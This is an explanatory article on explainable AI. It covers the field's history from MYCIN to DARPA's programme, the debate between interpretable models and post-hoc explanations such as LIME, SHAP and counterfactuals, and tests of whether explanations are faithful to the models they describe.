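# Explainable AI: interpretable models, the aims of explanation, and the focus on one user and one system

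## What explainable AI is and what it is for

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests ways of making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It deals mostly with systems that learn from data, because the people who build such a system do not specify how it should reach its answers and often cannot tell afterwards how it did. The name spread through a research programme announced in 2016 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, but the problem is about forty years older.

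### Learned models and black boxes

A lender might use a credit model to help decide on personal loans. The lender has records of each past borrower's income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job, and of whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It compares the formula's predictions with what the borrowers did, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting learned model gives each new application a score, which here is the estimated chance that the applicant will not repay. A loan officer sees the score and approves or refuses the loan. The applicant never operates the system but is affected by the decision. A regulator checks whether the lender's decisions comply with the law.

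If the model had only one weight for each of the four inputs, anybody could see how much income or a missed payment changes the score. But the lender might train a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, each combining results from the layer before. Such a model can have many thousands of parameters, and large language models have billions. The developers can inspect every parameter, but they will not find one that stands for something a loan officer would recognise, such as unstable income, and the effect of each parameter depends on the others. So the developers can recompute a score exactly and still be unable to explain why it was high. Computer Weekly quoted a similar point from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that the behaviour of general-purpose models is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

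A model is commonly called a "black box" when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. The term also covers models that are kept secret. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, cites four complaints about algorithms distinguished by the computer scientist Ed Felten: the owner may keep the algorithm confidential, it may be too complex for a layperson, it may use defensible information and still produce unreasonable decisions, or people may understand it well enough but want to know whether it is consistent with a legal or moral code. XAI techniques most directly address complexity. An applicant facing a confidential algorithm first needs its owner to disclose it, and an applicant who thinks the criteria are unjust may already understand them.

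Saeed and Omlin (2021), in their survey of surveys *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe two kinds of black-box system that do not need explaining. Mistakes by the first kind have no severe consequences. The second kind handles problems that people have studied and tested thoroughly, such as sorting mail by postal code. Wrongly refusing a loan has severe consequences, so a lender that wanted to leave its model unexplained would have to show that it is of the second kind.

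### The parts of an explanation

An explanation needs an explainer, which is someone or something that gives it, and an explainee, who receives it. It also needs an explanandum, which is the thing to be explained, and some content that passes between explainer and explainee. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative member of a target group understand the explanandum, in a given context and for a given goal.

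In the lending case, the explainee could be the applicant, the explanandum could be the refusal, and the goal could be to decide whether to appeal. The content might be a list of the factors that raised the score, a comparison with a similar person who got the loan, or two sentences of plain English. If the explainee were instead a developer looking for a bug, the same content would probably be useless.

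The word "contributes" in that definition allows for explanations that take several exchanges, which is how people usually explain things to one another. One of the older definitions that Leue and colleagues compare is stricter and requires the information to make any representative of the group understand. By that standard, a refusal letter that baffles a typical applicant is not an explanation, even if it is accurate. Leue and colleagues also allow the explainer and the explanandum to be different systems. The lender could run a second program that probes the credit model and reports on it, but the report might be wrong about the model.

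Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why this applicant got this score. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, including which inputs matter in general, where it is accurate and where it tends to fail. Neither kind can be inferred from the other. For example, a missed payment might decide the case of an applicant with a low income and make almost no difference to one with a high income, so a correct explanation of the first applicant's refusal would be a poor guide to the model as a whole. The applicant mostly wants a local explanation, while the regulator, who has to judge thousands of decisions together, also needs a global one.

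Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 papers and found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean or whether they differ. The dispute is partly about whether people can read a model directly or need someone to explain it afterwards.

### From expert systems to deep learning

The first AI programs with explanation facilities were expert systems, which applied if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began developing in the early 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its makers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that explanation started as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the group saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions.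 Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. During a consultation, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried under each goal and a record of which had failed and why. WHY moved up the tree, and HOW moved down it. In a sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN then displays the rule it is working on. It has already established three properties of the organism, and if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. When the physician asks HOW MYCIN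 established one of the three properties, a laboratory stain, it answers that the physician entered it at question 11.

The text on the screen was a translation of the rule the program was applying, so it was almost guaranteed to match the program's reasoning, but it left a lot out. Mueller and colleagues use the example of a MYCIN rule that a patient with an infection who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. MYCIN could display the rule but had no information about why living there matters. Critics in the 1980s called this the myth of recap as explanation, and a second generation of systems tried to fit the explanation to what the user knew and wanted.

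When MYCIN's makers surveyed 200 physicians, high-quality explanation came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But MYCIN was hard to use in practice, because someone had to type in the patient's data by hand, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes. Expert systems went out of favour, and explanation research declined with them. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Interest returned with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Explanation was now harder, since a neural network contains no hand-written rules to translate.

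### The DARPA programme

David Gunning, who created the programme, presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), show one user and one system, an arrangement that critics of the field later singled out. The user wants to know why the system did what it did and not something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. Gunning's target was the end user, who depends on the system's decisions or recommendations, and his stated aim was to help such people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One example in Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations are false alarms.

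Work began in May 2017 and ran for four years. Eleven teams built systems, some by modifying neural networks to learn more explainable features, some by training models with a more readable structure, and some by probing finished models from outside. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. Gunning and Aha held that nobody could measure an explanation's effectiveness automatically, because it depends on whether the explanation helps a person. The evaluation plan therefore compared people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a conventional system. It covered their satisfaction, their mental model of the system (their idea of what it does and when it fails), their task performance, and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

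About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online crowd-work platforms. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the manager who took over from Gunning, lists what the programme learned:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the user to need help.
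- They help more when the AI is wrong, and particularly in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can itself hurt performance.
- Letting users give the system advice raises their trust well beyond what explanations achieve alone.

These one-line findings do not include effect sizes, so we cannot tell from them how large the benefits were. The preference in the first line is also weak evidence of usefulness, since people can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

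*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) gives a fuller account from one of the teams. Participants played a specially made game within StarCraft II, first alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the same kind of helpers plus explanations. They could choose when to use the AI. With explanations, they got better at telling when the AI would do well or badly, and their joint performance with it improved. The team found no significant evidence of improvement without explanations. It also reported that participants started out with "impressively wrong mental models". The result is encouraging, but the players had a strong incentive to study the explanations, and a busy loan officer may not.

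The programme's intended audience widened over time. Turek's slides show developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators as separate groups with separate needs. Policymakers and regulators want to see that patterns of decisions are defensible and meet legal requirements. A recent critique, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), argues that XAI methods have mainly benefited developers who use them for debugging, even though DARPA had aimed at end users. Mueller and colleagues suspected the same of the expert systems of the 1980s.

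### The aims, and where they conflict

Researchers give many reasons for wanting explanations. Five of them cover most of the field, and in the lending case they come to this:

- Understanding: the loan officer should know roughly how the model arrives at its scores and where it is weak.
- Trust: the officer should be willing to depend on the model while accepting the risk that it fails.
- Calibrated reliance: the officer should follow the score when it is right and override it when it is wrong.
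- Finding faults: developers and the regulator should be able to detect errors, bias and irrelevant patterns that the model picked up in training.
- Contesting decisions: the applicant should learn enough about a refusal to challenge it.

Understanding a system, trusting it and using it well are separate aims, because an explanation can succeed by exposing a fault and so lowering trust. If the loan officer learns that a high score rests on a typing error in the income field, the officer should trust that score less. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes how many studies nevertheless assume that explanations increase trust, which Kästner and colleagues named the explainability-trust hypothesis.

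The conflict is sharper when the explainer wants the explainee to agree. MYCIN's makers listed persuasion among their reasons for explanation, alongside understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. They reasonably wanted to persuade physicians, who are responsible for acting on the advice and sometimes need convincing that it is sound. But Mueller and colleagues warn that telling users that the best physicians in the country contributed to a system may get them to adopt it without teaching them anything about its limits. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites studies of large language models in which explanations made users rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, so the explanations would seem successful if judged by trust.

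Understanding a system does not always lead to good decisions. Turek's slides summarise one of the DARPA studies, in which radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition, which is more useful to someone checking the algorithm than to the patient.

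The remaining aims conflict on how much to disclose and to whom. A developer looking for faults wants as much detail as possible, but that much detail would overwhelm a loan officer who has a few minutes per application. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs specific reasons, but the lender may want to keep the model confidential or may worry that future applicants will use the reasons to game the score.

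## Models that can be read and models that are explained afterwards

A lender can explain why it refused a loan in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow, so the calculation itself is the explanation. Or it can use a complicated model and run a separate procedure afterwards to explain each score, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Researchers disagree about what to call these approaches and about whether post-hoc explanations are good enough for decisions as serious as a diagnosis or a prison sentence.

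### The dispute over definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what other useful information people can get from it. A model is transparent as a whole, which Lipton called simulatability, if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. It is transparent in its parts if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The training algorithm can also be transparent, for instance if there is a proof that it always arrives at the same solution.

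A model may have one of these properties and lack another. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, each weight may be clear, but nobody can work through a sum with ten thousand of them. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, and thought that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. Even a weight that looks clear can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age.

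Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability much more broadly, as being able to explain something to people or put it in terms they can understand. A neural network that comes with a good explanation program would count as interpretable under this definition. One test they proposed is whether someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output for a given input. Researchers can measure this ability in an experiment, and they now also call it "simulatability".

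The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explanations much more sharply. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she defines an interpretable model as one whose form the designer has restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. A lender might require, for example, that an extra missed payment never lowers the risk score. An explanation, in the field's usual sense, is a separate model meant to copy most of a black box's behaviour. Rudin would rather call such copies "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

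Many authors do not distinguish "explanation" from "interpretation", and *XAI Handbook* (2021) found that most definitions treat the two alike. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) describes a usage in which "explainable" is the stronger term because it requires people to understand the model's internal logic. This is almost the opposite of Rudin's usage. The review then ignores the difference between the terms because so many of the studies it covers also ignore it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) cites Miller, who defines interpretability as how well a person can understand a decision in a given context, and explanation as the act of explaining the decision to people.

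Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) tried to clarify these terms in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*. They treat interpretation as the meaning a particular person gives to something, and explaining as producing a more interpretable object from a less interpretable one. A small decision tree that imitates a neural network could then be an explanation for a statistician but not for a loan applicant. They also read Rudin as using "interpretable" and "explainable" almost interchangeably, although Rudin complains that reviews overlook a "chasm" between the two.

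Leue and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and the transparency standard IEEE 7001-2021 both recognise a need for explainability, but find no universally applicable definition of it. They cite an analysis of the Act which concluded that its rules are too abstract to yield specific measures. If a law required "interpretable" credit models without defining the term, a lender using a neural network and an explanation program might comply under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition but not under Rudin's.

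### Models that people can read

The simplest interpretable credit model is a points table. Suppose every applicant starts with 20 risk points. A missed payment in the past two years adds 25, debts above half of annual income add 15, and less than a year in the current job adds 10. The lender refuses anyone with 50 points or more, so an applicant with a missed payment and a new job gets 55 and is refused. The loan officer, the applicant and the regulator can all redo the sum and see what the table leaves out, such as savings.

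Rudin gives a real example from criminal justice, a model that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five lines, all about age and prior arrests, and each adds or subtracts one point. Someone who leaves at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. Someone aged 40 or older with the same record would have 0 points and a risk of 26.9%.

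An algorithm chose the table's lines and points from data, although the table looks like a rule of thumb. The algorithm searched for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that make the prediction error as small as possible, with a penalty for every line to keep the table short. In a similar method for lists of if-then rules, a penalty of 0.01 per rule means the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches are hard for computers because whole-number points do not allow the small, gradual adjustments that work for neural networks. Building a scoring table by hand is also hard, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying.

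Additive models are more flexible because they replace the fixed points for each input with a curve. An extra $1,000 of debt can then change the score substantially for someone who owes little and hardly at all for someone who owes a lot. The score is still a sum, and a reader can look at each curve separately. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a recognition prize. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on the data.

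### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was for hospitals to admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-learning system trained on one of the same datasets produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

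Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it could have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. So the project used logistic regression, a simple linear method that was less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

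Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They trained an additive model that also includes some pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, where contributions can be added together. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional map for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. A patient at −2.2 on the log-odds scale has about a 10% chance of dying, and one extra point raises that chance to about 23%.

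The finished model had 56 terms, and the asthma term again lowered the risk. A doctor could delete or redraw it without changing the other terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the 1990s project had missed both.

The additive model seems to have lost little or no accuracy by being readable. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The additive model scored 0.858, the better of two black boxes 0.849, and logistic regression 0.843. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

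However, the patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so rating asthma patients as low-risk improves a model's AUC. A comparison of test accuracy alone would therefore have favoured keeping the dangerous asthma term. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

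Reading the model was also not enough. Someone had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and for chest pain the team could only recommend further investigation. A model can also be too large to read in full. The same team's model for predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000 terms, so the team sorted them by how much they raised a particular patient's risk and looked at the top six.

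### Imitating the model near one case: LIME

If the lender insists on a neural network, someone has to explain its scores from outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, that imitates the original only for cases similar to the one in question. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs nothing from the original model except its outputs. It works like this:

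1. Describe the case as a list of features that a person would recognise and that can be on or off. For a text, these could be the words it contains. For a loan application, "off" could mean replacing the applicant's income with a typical one.
2. Switch off random selections of features to create thousands of altered cases.
3. Run the original model on each altered case and record its output.
4. Give each altered case a weight, which is smaller the more the case differs from the original.
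5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to these results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where x is the case, f is the original model, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation ξ(x) is the candidate with the lowest total. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

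L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered cases. Each case is written as z in the form that the original model takes as input and as z′ in the on-off form. Its weight is πₓ(z). Ribeiro and colleagues made Ω a hard limit on the number of features.

"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably do much worse elsewhere. This post-hoc explanation revealed the same sort of problem that reading the pneumonia model had revealed.

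But a linear surrogate fits badly if the original model is strongly nonlinear even among similar cases. The features used in the explanation may also be unable to express the model's reason. For example, a list of image patches can't show that a model labels photos "retro" because they are sepia-toned. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also emphasises that a local surrogate is accurate only for part of the model.

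### Dividing up the score: Shapley values

LIME produces a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the model's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another method of doing this, called SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff fairly among players in game theory. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff.

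Suppose the credit score is again the chance of default, in percent. If we know neither income nor debt, the score is 40, the average for all applicants. It is 60 if we know only income, 30 if we know only debt, and 45 if we know both. We want to divide the change from 40 to 45 between the two inputs. An input's effect depends on whether we already know the other one, so we calculate it in both orders and take the average.

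| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 to 60: +20 | 60 to 45: −15 |
| Debt first | 30 to 45: +15 | 40 to 30: −10 |
| Average | +17.5 | −12.5 |

Income gets +17.5 and debt gets −12.5, which sum to the change of 5. For any number of inputs n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when we know only those inputs. The last bracket is the change in score from adding i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so programs often estimate the values from a sample.

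Separately, income adds 20 points and debt subtracts 10, which would give a score of 50. The actual score is 45 because the combination of this income with this debt subtracts another 5. The Shapley calculation splits those 5 points equally between income and debt, so a loan officer who sees +17.5 and −12.5 cannot tell that there was an interaction.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or the third property, but Lundberg and Lee derived weights with which its regression produces Shapley values.

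The result depends on what "unknown" means, because most models cannot run with a blank field. If debt is unknown, we could fill in the debt figures of random past borrowers, or only of borrowers with the applicant's income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices give the same result only if the inputs are independent of each other, and income and debt usually are not. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They also warn against reading attributions as causes. An attribution of +17.5 for income does not mean that a raise would reduce the applicant's score by 17.5, or make the applicant more likely to repay.

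For linear models with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The lender could calculate this directly and would hardly need SHAP.

### Looking for a change that flips the decision: counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that state what would have had to be different for the output to change, rather than dividing up the score. To find such a counterfactual explanation, a program varies the applicant's data, runs the model on each version, and keeps the smallest change that turns the refusal into an approval. Someone must first define "smallest", for instance by deciding how many dollars of debt count as much as a year in a job.

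In the points table above, the applicant with 55 points had a missed payment (25 points) and a new job (10 points). One counterfactual is that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had been in the job for a year, since the total would have been 45. This omits the missed payment, which added more than twice as many points. It is equally true that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed a payment. Either change alone would have reversed the decision, so neither was necessary. Counterfactuals may appeal to lenders who want to keep a model secret, because they disclose so little of it, but that does not make them good advice for applicants.

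### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, the effort to explain black-box models is mostly misdirected. The main objection is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and a judge or loan officer does not know which one.

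An explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

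Other explanations give too little detail to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps of the same photo that look nearly identical, although one is meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the photo affect the output, but not how the network uses them.

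Rudin also has practical objections. Judges have to combine the score with facts that are not in the data. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

The practical objections are weaker arguments against complicated models than they seem. Rudin says the documentation for COMPAS suggests that the model would be readable if the company published it, so its main problem is secrecy. Typing errors would affect a readable model that adds up 130 inputs as much as a complicated one.

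The argument about faithfulness is stronger, but it applies mainly to explanations that imitate the model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only a complete description of a model is completely faithful to it, and claim only that LIME is accurate near one case. A counterfactual does not imitate the model, and the lender can check whether it is true by running the model on the altered application. So Rudin goes too far in saying that explanations "must be wrong". They must leave something out, though, and what they omit can be important, like the missed payment above. Lipton is more sympathetic to black boxes but shares part of the worry. If developers optimise explanations to satisfy people, they may get plausible but misleading ones, much as universities have cited "leadership" to justify admissions decisions that disguised discrimination.

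### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and debts. This matters because a hospital would not choose a readable model that misses more cancers, whatever its other advantages. DARPA's announcement of its XAI programme included a graph in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but Rudin points out that the graph has no units and is not based on data.

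One counterexample is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In another project, on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

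Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to do well. Data are finite, so many different models may fit them almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. Even if it is right, finding the simple model may take a lot of computation.

Other comparisons give a mixed picture:

- *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a study of reoffending in which interpretable models did just as well as black boxes.
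- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests on 16 drug-research tasks, in which black boxes were more accurate but the penalty for using a readable model was limited.
- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model.

The last of these also tests Rudin's alternative more directly. It builds new predictors from the post-hoc explanations alone, and the one built from SHAP reached 0.895. The explanations carried almost as much information about the task as the additive model did, and the lender would keep the black box's extra accuracy. But the study acknowledges that a predictor could do well even if the explanations misrepresent the black box, and that its method cannot show whether people would understand them. It also compared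 the black box with only one type of readable model, and another type might have been as accurate. For tabular data, a readable model seems to lose little accuracy and sometimes none, but a lender has to measure the loss each time. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the trade-off contentious and notes that it is hard to settle because interpretability has no objective measure.

A different reply is that readable models take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that the real trade-off is between interpretability and efficiency, because specialists have to build their knowledge into the model. Rudin agrees that this takes effort and that many organisations lack suitable staff, but thinks the effort is a smaller burden than a flawed model when the stakes are high. A company would also struggle to sell a model that consists of three rules, because anyone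 could copy them.

Rudin's claim is hardest to extend to images and language. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, accepts that readable models can match black boxes on tables but notes that deep networks do well on images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, so there is no point in giving it a readable weight. Rudin's colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a photo with parts of training photos. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, for example, the classifier matches the head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows and adds up the similarities. These classifiers were about as accurate as the networks the team derived them from. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see which parts matched but not what made them similar.

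Nobody has built a readable model that can translate, summarise or hold a conversation as well as a large language model. Lipton warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that matches human abilities on complex tasks, and that we should not give up predictive power without a good reason.

Rudin's policy proposals are still defensible despite this objection. The stronger proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under the stronger rule, a lender whose model uses four inputs might well have to give up its neural network, but a company could keep using a language model to summarise medical records.

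### Mechanistic interpretability

Large language models are also a main subject of mechanistic interpretability, a subfield of XAI that studies the internal parts of neural networks to work out what they compute. This resembles reverse-engineering a program without the source code. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's internal activity as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and some correspond to concepts that people recognise. Researchers then trace how features affect one another and the output, and they call a chain of these effects a circuit.

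They can test their findings by intervening. If a feature in the lender's network seems to represent unstable income, they can suppress it and see whether the scores of applicants with irregular earnings change. LIME and SHAP can show that the income field affects the score, but as normally used, they don't show what the network computes from that field before it produces the score.

Mechanistic interpretability falls between the two approaches. Like LIME, it is post-hoc, because researchers apply it to a finished model that nobody designed to be readable. But they use it to try to find out how the model works, which is the aim Lipton called transparency. Lipton said the division was not absolute, and gave as an example techniques that analyse a trained model to find out which parameters matter.

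Rudin's worry about imitations also applies to sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the network's activity only approximately and may miss something that matters. Even a complete and correct map of a large network could be too big for anyone to follow, so the network would still not be interpretable in the way a points table is. A loan applicant could do little with a diagram of several hundred features. Someone would have to condense it into a few reasons, and might leave out the one that decided the case.

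## Whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the output. All the aims of explanation depend on this. Suppose the lender's explanation program names a short time in the current job as the main reason for a refusal, when the neural network mostly used a missed payment. The loan officer misunderstands the model and cannot tell when to override it, the regulator looks for faults in the wrong place, and the applicant appeals on a point that hardly mattered. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that developers should therefore check faithfulness before assessing anything else about an explanation. Developers can do this without recruiting users.

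An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to the model. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM gives an example from medical imaging. A heat map meant to show why a system had diagnosed pneumonia covered a large part of one area of the lung. It could not show whether the system had reacted to cloudiness in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture from the scanner. Clinicians in this position tend to assume that the system used what they would have used.

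The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was faithful to the model but medically implausible. The researchers noticed the problem with the model because the rule was implausible, and a more convincing explanation would have hidden it.

### Deleting features and scrambling the model

The most direct test of an explanation is to delete the features it identifies as important and see whether the output changes. If a score depends mainly on debts and missed payments, replacing those two entries with typical values should change the score more than replacing the other two. But deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photo full of grey rectangles, and the output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing.

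One remedy is Remove and Retrain, or ROAR, which retrains the model without the supposedly important features and measures the effect. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, so they cannot retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the loan. The new model might partly reconstruct an applicant's debts from income, for example, which would make debts look less important than they were to the original model.

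Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed as those weights were replaced. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

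The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. People had found these maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network classified a picture as "bird".

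Judging by eye was misleading for other methods too. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But by then the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were already unrelated to those in the original map.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does not settle which methods are good. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. The 2021 paper also notes that in general nobody knows what the "correct" map is.

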